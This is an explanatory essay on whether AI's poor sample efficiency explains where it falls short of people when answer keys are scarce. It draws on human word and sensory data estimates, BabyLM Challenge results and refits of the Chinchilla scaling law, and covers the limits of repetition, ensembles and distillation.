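# Does sample efficiency explain where AI falls short of people when answer keys are scarce?

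## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. AI systems now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but they need far more examples than people do to learn many ordinary skills, such as driving. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that a teenager learns to drive in under a hundred hours. By 2025, Waymo's robot taxis had driven for millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow.

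One explanation of this uneven record is that AI learns little from each attempt, which matters less when answers are easy to check. In mathematics, a computer can check them automatically, so a machine can practise without limit and do well despite learning little each time. In other kinds of work, answers are harder to check, so the machine can't make up for this weakness with more practice. Much of radiology, the reading of medical images such as X-rays and CT scans, seems to be work of this kind.

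### How a network learns

A neural network is a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. Engineers feed the network an example, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each adjustment changes very little, but over millions of examples they add up to a network that also does well on new cases, provided those cases resemble the ones it trained on.

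The right output for an image is usually a label, the answer that a person or a later test attached to that example, such as "cancer" for a scan. Text doesn't need to be labelled this way, because the next word can serve as the label. Developers hide the word, have the network guess it, and then reveal it. They use this method for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text or images. They measure text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word.

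A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not yet do a job reliably. Developers therefore train it on experts' worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The grader may be a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an attempt is correct. Where no verifier exists, a person or another model can grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), describes reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data. The developer uses computing power to generate attempts and check them with a verifier until some are good, then trains the model to predict those, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages.

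A grade is a thin sort of lesson. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* puts it at roughly one bit of learning per attempted task, and for a plain pass or fail that is the ceiling. If the model passes with probability *p*, the grade carries on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That comes to one bit when the model passes half the time, about 0.08 bits when it passes once in a hundred attempts, and nothing when it never passes. Hence Patel's remark that the model must already have some chance of hitting on the solution, and hence the need for expert examples beforehand. Long tasks make matters worse, since a model that practises on month-long projects would earn about one bit a month.

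After training, developers usually freeze the parameters. A frozen model can still pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. People disagree about whether the model learns anything new this way or only draws on what it learned in training.

An answer key is a supply of correct answers, or of quick automatic checks, against which a learner's attempts can be graded. Software that checks proofs is an answer key for mathematics. Biopsy results are an answer key for cancer scans, though they are slow and expensive to get. Data can exist without a key, as when a hospital has a million scans but no trustworthy answer for any of them. A key can also exist before any data has been collected. A chess program can start with no recorded games and still have a perfect key in the rules.

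### Three quantities that people confuse

Much of the disagreement over sample efficiency comes from people counting different things. The broadest count includes all the data in a human lifetime or a whole training run. This count gives the most startling ratios, such as Patel's estimate that the largest models are trained on close to a million times as many words as a person encounters growing up.

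A narrower count includes only the extra data that an already educated person, or an already pretrained model, needs to learn one new skill. In one of Patel's examples, a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Comparisons become misleading when they use the narrow count for a person and the broad one for a machine, as when a writer compares a teenager's driving lessons with a car company's entire archive. Samuel Knoche, whose 2026 post on the forum LessWrong disputes the gap, objects that people do not learn to drive in thirty hours, but adapt to driving after some two decades of pretraining. Patel responds by adding the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience, which he says still leaves a difference of three to four orders of magnitude. Sixteen years of waking life is roughly 90,000 hours, so the machines' experience would have to be around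 a hundred million hours or more. Whether it is that large depends on whose cars one counts and whether one includes simulated driving.

Another measure is the number of graded answers a learner needs. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice. In a common form of reinforcement learning, Patel notes, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. The number of graded answers can be huge even when there is almost no outside data. DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero started with the rules and no human games, then played some 40 million games against itself, with the result of each game as its grade. At an hour per game and sixteen hours of play a day for seventy years, that is about a hundred human lifetimes of practice.

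A learner needs *n*(*P*) examples to reach performance *P*. The gap in sample efficiency between a machine and a person is the machine's *n*(*P*) divided by the person's. It depends on the choice of *P*, the unit of counting, and each learner's prior, meaning what it assumes or already knows before it sees the data for the task. The choice of *P* matters, for example, in guessing the next word of a text. Language models passed people at this years ago, so the amount of data they used to reach their present level is a poor guide to how much they would have needed to match a person.

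A model may also be trained on more data than it needs. Text has been abundant, and developers have generally found it cheaper to add more than to get the most out of each page. The size of a training set is therefore an upper limit on *n*(*P*), and perhaps a loose one.

### The argument in steps

With the terms fixed, the argument goes like this:

1. For many skills, people need much less data than deep-learning systems to reach the same performance.
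2. The gap survives a fair count, one that allows for what evolution, the senses and earlier life have given people.
3. Making models larger does not close it.
4. Where an answer key exists, practice in bulk makes up for the gap.
5. So AI will fall short of people where no answer key exists.

Patel supplies most of the material for the first four steps. Some people regard evolution as humanity's pretraining, but he argues that the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes (though its three billion letters take up less than one at two bits each), of which only 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more probably produced good settings for learning, including the goals that learning serves. The storage argument seems to rule out inheriting knowledge in bulk, but it leaves open how much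 a small inheritance helps. A useful prior can be very short. For example, the assumption that a cat is still a cat in the other corner of the picture takes a line or two of code and greatly reduces the number of examples an image network needs.

He points to blind or deaf people, who take in far less sensory information than others but have the same general intelligence. This makes it hard to attribute human learning to how much people see and hear.

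Patel's argument from new skills is better, because it would hold even if his others failed. Suppose training on trillions of tokens only gives a model what evolution gave people. An educated person still does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, and Patel says a pretrained model does. As evidence, he cites firms such as Mercor and Surge, which recruit specialists to produce examples for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. He counts at least hundreds of experts behind each skill, and the industry earns billions of dollars a year. This is good evidence of what developers buy but weaker evidence of what models need, since developers may be paying for dependable work across thousands of odd cases rather than the basic competence of a new employee.

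Patel calculates that even unlimited parameters would cut a model's data requirement only about tenfold. He bases this on a published scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. He also doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved greatly in recent years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this view some support, suggesting that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

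The fourth step describes what developers do in mathematics and programming, where they reward the attempts that a verifier accepts (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). It requires that the model already succeed sometimes and that the practice tasks resemble the real ones.

The last step needs the most care because it does not follow from the other four. It also assumes that only an answer key can substitute for sample efficiency, which Patel does not assume. He expects developers to cover the common tasks of office work by training on them directly, partly with examples bought from experts. He expects this to make money however wasteful the training is, because one trained model serves billions of sessions. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further. It considers the objection that AI will need millions of worked examples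 of every job, and concludes that data shortages will slow the early stages of rapid AI progress but won't stop that progress from accelerating.

The argument can still be right about particular fields. If it is, giving a machine an answer key should improve its performance there even with no new raw data, and adding more unchecked data should help much less.

### Who holds what

Patel thinks that the gap is real and that people learn on a different curve, but that models can be very valuable without closing it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, takes the brain as proof that a far better learning algorithm exists. In 2025 he guessed that AI built on it would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". Yarrow Bouchard argues in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) that general intelligence requires fast learning and that bigger models will not provide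 it. Bouchard puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Knoche believes that unfair comparisons account for most of the gap and that known methods can close most of the rest by using more computing.

Byrnes and Bouchard agree that current algorithms lack something basic, but they disagree about how soon someone will find it. Byrnes reasons that the brain's design has to fit into a small genome, so the missing idea may be fairly simple, and that getting from its first impressive results to superhuman ability would take very little further work. Bouchard answers that nobody can forecast a discovery in basic science, and that confident forecasts about AI have a poor record. They disagree less about timing than their tone suggests, since Byrnes also doubted that the discovery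 would happen within five years.

We can't tell much about when AGI will arrive just from knowing that current models lack something. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point by asking how much of a new paradigm AGI would need and listing landmarks on the way to current models, several only a few years apart. Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that he expected AGI within a decade or two.

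### Other reasons a machine might fall short

A machine can do worse than people in a field without an answer key for reasons that have little to do with how efficiently it learns. Five of these reasons are common enough to check in every case.

- The data exist and the developer cannot get them. Privacy keeps hospital scans in hospital archives, and therapists rarely record their sessions. This reason shades into sample efficiency, because a learner that needed less would mind the locked archive less. The informative cases are those where a developer did get the archive.
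- The model perceives badly. It may reason well about a scan that someone describes to it in words and still misread the image. More practice at reasoning would then do little good.
- The setting changes. A model that trained on one hospital's machines and patients can stumble at another hospital, even though it had all the data it needed for the first.
- Hardware keeps the model small. The network that steers a car has to fit into the car's computer, which Knoche considers a major factor in self-driving. Knoche gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but it would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.
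- Rules keep the model out of use. Licensing and liability can hold back a machine that does the work well, in which case employment figures say more about the rules than about the machine. The fact that hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to take over, does not by itself show that AI reads scans badly.

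## Language: a child's words and a model's training text

Most comparisons between people and AI begin with language, because both learn it from words and words are easy to count. But the counts depend on many choices.

### A lifetime of words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years is about 105,000 hours, which gives roughly 200 million words by adulthood. He compares this with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens to get his ratio of close to a million.

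The ratio approaches a million only at the top of that range. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, or 75,000 times the young adult's total. At 200 trillion tokens, the ratio is 750,000.

Estimates of how many words a person encounters are just as uncertain. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, uses a rough upper limit of a million words a month for the speech around a child, which is close to Patel's rate, and 100,000 a month for children who hear little speech. A twenty-year-old who heard speech at the higher rate and read two or three books a week for years might reach 400 million words, while one who heard little speech and hardly read would have encountered about 30 million. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025), in *BabyBabelLM*, estimate that learners of English encounter under 100 million words from infancy to maturity.

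| Person | Words met | Ratio to 20 trillion tokens | Ratio to 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, little speech or reading (Frank) | 30 million | 500,000 | 5 million |
| Mature speaker, upper limit (Jumelet and colleagues) | 100 million | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Age 18 (Patel) | 200 million | 75,000 | 750,000 |
| Age 20, keen reader (Frank) | 400 million | 37,500 | 375,000 |

The first row matters most. Frank points out that children who hear far less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Such a child has heard only about 6 million words by age five. So the 200 million words are an upper limit on what a person needs, just as a training set is an upper limit on what a model needs.

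The ratio also keeps rising as training sets grow. Frank gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about 2,000 times Patel's human total. Training sets have since grown 40- to 400-fold, and the models have become far better. Because the ratio has risen as models improved, it mostly reflects how much text developers could get and afford to use.

Frank still thinks that a real gap would remain after better accounting, because adults pass most of the tests given to language models without having read nearly as much text. He offers three possible explanations. Children may be born with concepts of objects, agents and events, or with brain wiring that makes such concepts quick to learn. They can also see and touch the things that words refer to. And much of the language they hear comes in conversation, from adults who simplify their speech and respond to the child. He also cautions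 that researchers tend to give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard reasoning problems.

### What the senses add

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, quantified the sensory explanation in a 2024 lecture. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. By this estimate, a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data through the eyes alone as the model gets from all its text.

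The least reliable number in LeCun's estimate is the 10 bytes a second per fibre. In 2006, Koch and colleagues estimated from measurements of guinea-pig retinas that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. With roughly a million fibres, that is 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see largely the same scene. If the second eye adds only a fifth to what the first one sends, the two corrections together reduce the four-year-old's total to about 86 terabytes, which is about the size of a training set of 40 trillion tokens.

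Patel counts tokens instead and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions through all the senses by adulthood, far less than a frontier model's text. The measured retinal rate gives about 4.5 million billion bits over those eighteen years. To fit that into 100 billion tokens, each token would have to represent about 45,000 bits, compared with 16 bits per text token in LeCun's calculation. Some compression of this kind is reasonable, because a child looking at a wall receives millions of bits a second, and nearly all of them repeat those from the second before. But nobody knows how many bits a token should represent, so counting bits can't settle whether a child takes in more data than a model.

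Patel's example of blind and deaf people is better evidence. All of LeCun's petabyte arrives through the optic nerve, so a person born blind gets none of it. Patel notes that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Helen Keller lost both her sight and hearing at nineteen months, yet she learned language from words spelled into her hand and earned a university degree. She is an imperfect test case because she could see and hear for those first nineteen months and later had a private teacher.

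Such cases are weaker evidence against Frank's idea that the senses give words their meaning, since a blind child still picks up cups, bumps into tables and finds out what "heavy" means. A little sensory experience of the right kind might be enough to give words meaning, and a model trained only on text has none.

### What a genome can hold

The genome is too small to list the strengths of a newborn's brain connections the way a file lists a model's parameters. This is a problem for the other popular correction, that evolution was humanity's pretraining. At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome comes to 750 megabytes for the entire body. Patel puts the largest current models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, which take up 10 terabytes at two bytes each, about 13,000 times the size of the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells,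 and storing just one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes.

The genome can hold recipes, though. These might include a rule for how a synapse changes with use, a wiring plan for connecting brain regions that is repeated millions of times during growth, and a set of drives such as hunger, curiosity and an interest in faces. Adam Marblestone, a guest on Patel's podcast, thinks the drives were the more important product of evolution. In machine learning terms, they are loss functions, the measures of error that training is meant to reduce. Even a short loss function could save a lot of data. For example, a baby who likes faces and voices will spend its waking hours near people who talk to it.

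The 750 megabytes limit the recipe's length, but a short recipe can still be hard to find. Natural selection shaped this one over hundreds of millions of years. Each attempt took a lifetime, and the feedback was little more than the number of surviving offspring. So even if Byrnes is right that the brain's missing idea may be fairly simple, we can't infer from that how soon anyone will find it.

### Models on a child's ration

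A more direct test is to give a model no more words than a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest among researchers, has done this since 2023. One track allows at most 100 million words of training text, and another allows at most 10 million. The official 100-million-word collection includes 28 million words of transcribed talk with children, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from the simplified English edition of Wikipedia (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants may substitute other text within the word limit.

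In the first two years, teams could also train on the text as many times as they liked. More passes gave better scores, which favoured teams with more computers, so since 2025 the organisers have limited training to about ten passes. A model in the larger track can still train on a billion words, counting repeats. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object that a child hears its words only once.

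The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual adults score around 90 per cent, and a panel taken together scores 96 per cent.

The winning entries have mostly changed the network or its training task. ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, lets each layer draw on all the layers before it. It scored 80 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 85 per cent after 100 million. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. It scored 86 per cent after training on 100 million words. Only a third of its training text was BabyLM material. Another third was educational web pages, and the rest was Cosmopedia, a collection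 of textbook-style writing produced by a larger language model. A word limit can't fully account for that help, because the larger model was trained on far more text.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first year in which the challenge limited passes over the training text. In the larger track, the best new entry on language tasks was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with a varying share of its words blanked out. It averaged 58.4 on those tasks, while the organisers' retrained GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. In the smaller track, the winner focused its training on the words it predicted worst and scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the best GPT-BERT. More computing power brought no clear benefit in either track.

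An entry by Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, tested something close to Frank's suggestion of helpful wiring. An ordinary language model retrieves features of earlier words. They added channels that retrieve how two words relate to each other. They had in mind experiments in which seven-month-old babies heard syllables in a pattern such as ABA and then recognised the pattern in new syllables. With 10 million words of training text, their best relational model scored 70.7 per cent on BLiMP, against 68.2 for the best standard model. The two kinds of model also differed in other ways, so the new channels may not explain the whole gain. Even if they do, 2.5 points is a small part of the gap between these models and an adult.

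### Attempts to imitate childhood

Every year many entrants have tried to make training more like the way children learn, with disappointing results. The most popular idea is a curriculum, in which the model trains on simple sentences before harder ones. Bazin and colleagues find that orderings fixed by hand do not consistently improve scores. Methods that adapt to the model's errors work better, though children may not learn that way.

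Training models on speech addressed to children has had mixed effects. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues review, the same kind of model scored 61 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, whether it trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. In *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, Binyamin (2026) found that child-directed speech helped models judge grammar when they trained on one language, while Wikipedia helped on tasks about meaning.

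Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model only on conversations between children and their caregivers. It scored 56 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 72 for an ordinary baseline. But it was better at telling a child's real reply to an adult's remark from a random one, a skill that conversation might be expected to teach. It succeeded 64 per cent of the time, against 58 for the baseline. Further training on pairs of real and random replies raised this to 68. Reinforcement learning, with a larger model's output as the standard, did not raise it.

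Adding pictures to the training text has done no better. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) announced a collection of paired images and text, and the version used since then has 2.9 million images with captions. The challenge has run an image-and-text track in two years, and no entry has beaten the organisers' own models in either. The organisers accept part of the blame, because entrants had to use image features that another network had already extracted. A captioned photograph also gives a model much less than a child gets from being in a kitchen and dropping things. The failure is therefore better evidence that these pictures are inadequate than that seeing doesn't help.

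In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, in which a larger model could respond to what the small one wrote. The winning model completed stories, which the larger model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 54.4 on language tasks, barely above the 54.1 that the organisers achieved with a simpler correction scheme. None of the interactive entries beat the best models trained only on text. For 2026 Choshen and colleagues merged the image and interaction tracks into the text tracks, partly because so few people had entered them.

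This evidence doesn't rule out Frank's explanations, but it gives them little support. A parent knows what the child is looking at and what the child wants, and no BabyLM teacher has had that information.

### What the small models learn

They learn everyday grammar well. In 2025 some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on BLiMP, though Llama had trained on trillions of tokens. Much of the learning also comes early. An older series of models that Bazin and colleagues discuss scored 59 per cent after training on a million words, 73 after 10 million and 80 after 100 million. Children reach adult-like syntax by about five, after hearing some 50 million words. For this skill, the gap in sample efficiency looks closer to a small multiple than to a factor of a hundred thousand, even after allowing for the model's repeated passes over its training text.

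Wilcox et al. (2025), who organise the BabyLM contest, conclude from its first year that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text. Bazin and colleagues are less impressed, because the models do much worse on rarer constructions. For example, to turn "The boy who is hungry is waiting" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front to make "Is the boy who is hungry waiting?" A learner who went by word order alone would move the first and say "Is the boy who hungry is waiting?" Yedetore and colleagues trained two networks on 9.6 million words of talk with children and tested them on such sentences. One favoured the correct rule in only 26 per cent of cases and the other in only 15 per cent, so both had picked up the wrong rule. Linguists have long used this construction to argue that children are born with some knowledge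 of grammar. The BabyLM results do not prove that claim, but they give no good reason to reject it.

Models do even worse on knowledge of the world. The table shows two sets of results from September 2026. The first is for the best model by Brasoveanu and colleagues, which ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track. The second comes from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, who compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track. An autonomous AI research system built the top entry.

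| Test | Score from guessing | Brasoveanu and colleagues, 100 million words | Ten leading entries, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 79 | 67–73 |
| Following objects as they move | 20 | 21 | 17–29 |
| Everyday physical sense | 37.5 | 36 | 36–41 |

On a separate test of basic world knowledge, where guessing scores 50, the model by Brasoveanu and colleagues scored 59.5, the highest in its track.

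The object-tracking test describes items going into and out of numbered boxes, then offers five versions of what one box contains. Even the better scores need careful interpretation. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that fill-in-the-blank models score about 42 per cent before any training, because the scoring method favours answers of a certain length and with common words. This advantage disappears as training goes on. In that study, the models did best on the stories with the most moves, which ought to be the hardest. So a score of 29 on this test may not mean that a model follows the story at all.

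The small models also fail to learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test them this way but had to give up. They cite earlier work suggesting that the first signs of in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, when the internal circuits for it form. That is roughly ten to twenty times Patel's figure for a human upbringing, and far more than the child learning a board game has heard.

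The next word serves as an answer key for both grammar and keeping track of a story, yet text teaches models grammar much better. Yang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Suppose a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, and later asks where the key is. A model can predict most words in most stories from the few words just before them, so it can earn nearly all its training reward without using the earlier part of the story. Nouns and verbs have to agree in almost every sentence, while few words depend on something like the key's location. The text therefore supplies a complete answer key without extra labeling, but seldom tests whether a model can keep track of a story. The rare cases would add up with unlimited text but may not with 10 million words, so the researchers hid more of the nearby clues during training to make the model rely on earlier text. Together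 with other changes, this raised its overall score from 42.02 to 42.25.

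## Language models trained on a fixed amount of text

BabyLM contestants are allowed to go over their text only about ten times. A developer without that limit could make hundreds of passes, build a much larger model or redesign the network. Large developers have more reason to try this each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. If computing power can substitute for text, using more of it could close part of the gap in sample efficiency.

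### How much text a larger model saves

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a scaling law to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team then built:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 20. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the error from having only *N* parameters, and B/D^b is the error from having seen only *D* tokens. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the experiments. The exponents *a* and *b* matter most, because they set how fast each error shrinks as *N*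 and *D* grow. With *b* at 0.28, doubling the amount of text reduces B/D^b by about 18 per cent.

The 2022 constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the results off the colours of a published plot and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 team confirmed, and rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. In the new fit, *a* is 0.348 and *b* is 0.366. These values imply that the best use of a computing budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for the Chinchilla model, whereas the 2022 constants implied about 70.

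Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the new fit, its loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is unavoidable, 0.081 comes from limited size and 0.075 from limited text. An infinitely large model would lose nothing to limited size, so it could match Chinchilla's loss with 0.156 coming from limited text, which would take only about 190 billion tokens.

The general result follows from how developers split a budget. Training costs about 6*ND* operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who adds 1 per cent to *N* must take 1 per cent from *D*. The first change cuts the size error by *a* per cent of itself and the second raises the data error by *b* per cent of itself. At the best split the two cancel:

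a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The size error is then *b*/*a* times the data error, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) · B/D^b. An infinitely large model that trains on only D′ tokens has the same loss when B/D′^b equals that sum, so

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

This comes to about 8.5 with the 2022 constants and 7 with the new ones. Patel calls it a "factor of ~10" in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result.

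Later fits let us check that. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to another collection of web text, assuming that *a* and *b* are equal. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted it to small models of their own. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small relative to its training text. This is a concern here because an infinitely large model is the extreme case. They correct the formula by raising the sum of the two errors to a power below 1. The derivation still holds because the new exponent applies to the whole sum, but the fitted values of *a* and *b* change.

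| Fit | *a* | *b* | Text saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |
| Videau and colleagues, earlier public runs, original formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| The same runs, corrected formula | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
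| Videau and colleagues, their own runs, original formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| The same runs, corrected formula | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel is right about the constants. For a thousandfold saving, both exponents would have to be about 0.1, and no fit in the table is close to that. The calculation also counts against the popular hope that people need less data because their networks are bigger. A brain has around 20 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters, but under the new fit, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would reduce the text it needs only about fourfold.

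The result applies to models with the best balance of size and text. Many small models are trained on far more text per parameter because they take less compute to run, and Kim and colleagues mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same formula gives a saving of about 180 times, mostly because such a model is too small for its text. Patel's figures for the largest models imply roughly 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which is close enough to the balanced ratio for his factor to apply.

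The law also assumes that the model reads each token once. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that it does not distinguish between new text and repeated text, and that it cannot represent a model doing worse because it is too large for its data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law predicted poorly when it was fitted to smaller runs and tested on runs with up to 50 times as much computing. Its advice on how to divide computing between model size and data has held up better, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

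Most of these fits describe models that predict text from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion models, which restore blanked-out words, should also grow roughly in proportion to their text. That shows only that *a* and *b* are about equal for these models, while the saving depends on how large the exponents are.

A more basic problem is that the law predicts loss, which is a poor measure of ability. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) trained models of 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. As the models grew, grammar scores levelled off early, while scores on the properties of everyday things kept rising when there was enough text. People are worse than language models at predicting the next word, so nobody can place a person on the loss curve.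 Patel's conclusion that people are on a different curve must therefore rest on comparisons of ability, which the law does not cover.

### Going over the same text again

The simplest way to spend more computing on a fixed text is to repeat it. In the summary that *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives of the work by Muennighoff and colleagues, about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, useful gains continue to about 16, and by 40 they have ended. The usual way to model this is to give *r* extra passes over *D* tokens the value of a smaller amount of fresh text:

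D_effective = D · [1 + R(1 − e^(−r/R))]

The first extra passes over the text count almost as much as new text, and later passes count for less and less. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that no number of passes can take the total beyond a ceiling, here *D*(1 + *R*).

Qin and colleagues found that the ceiling falls as models grow and as they get more text per parameter. Their constants imply a ceiling of about five times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but only 1.6 times for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is over a hundred times larger than any they trained. They also had a small language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as questions and answers or as a table. Training on these rewrites beat repeating the original text only for small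 models with little text. Some of the benefit may have come from the rewriting model's own, much larger training set, as with the textbook-style writing in GPT-BERT's training text. Qin and colleagues also mention, but did not test, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining as a way to use more computing to make up for limited text. In this method, a model learns how the documents in its own training text relate to each other and then writes new ones to train on.

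Repetition can also do harm. Kim and colleagues trained ordinary models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. After enough passes, the loss on new text began to rise because the models were overfitting, or memorising accidental details of the training text. Larger models did not solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much of the trouble came from a setting called weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every update, so a parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. Developers commonly set it at 0.1, following GPT-3, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. When they tuned weight decay for each model size, larger models performed better again, and the loss followed 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02, where *N* is the number of parameters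 in billions. The best ordinary model had a loss of 3.75. They estimate that ordinary training would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43, the limit for an infinitely large model. It would already need 2.09 times as much to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model they actually trained, so the gain hardly depends on extrapolation.

### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, whose predictions are then combined. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. If both the number and the size of the models grew without limit, the estimated loss would be 3.17, and ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That figure comes from one extrapolation on top of another. For the best ensemble they actually trained,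 five models of 1.4 billion parameters, ordinary training would need 3.75 times as much text to match the result.

Pooling helps because each model starts from different random parameters and meets the text in a different order, so it makes some mistakes that the others don't. For squared errors, an ensemble of *K* models has an average error of

shared error + (individual error − shared error)/K

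where the shared error is what any two of the models get wrong in common. Adding models removes the second part. It does nothing about the first, which includes whatever the text failed to teach all of them. Kim and colleagues cite a further explanation, that a single model tends to settle on one of several useful clues, while different models settle on different ones.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, build a theory of repeated passes on this formula. In their language models, which trained on 10 to 100 million tokens, the loss on new text reached its lowest point after 9 to 14 passes and then rose. In the theory, the late rise comes from differences between individual models, which pooling models into an ensemble reduces. An ensemble should therefore usually train for longer than a single model, and as computing grows, the number of models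 should grow at least as fast as the training time of each. The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Pooling delayed the best stopping point, and an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, using the same amount of computing.

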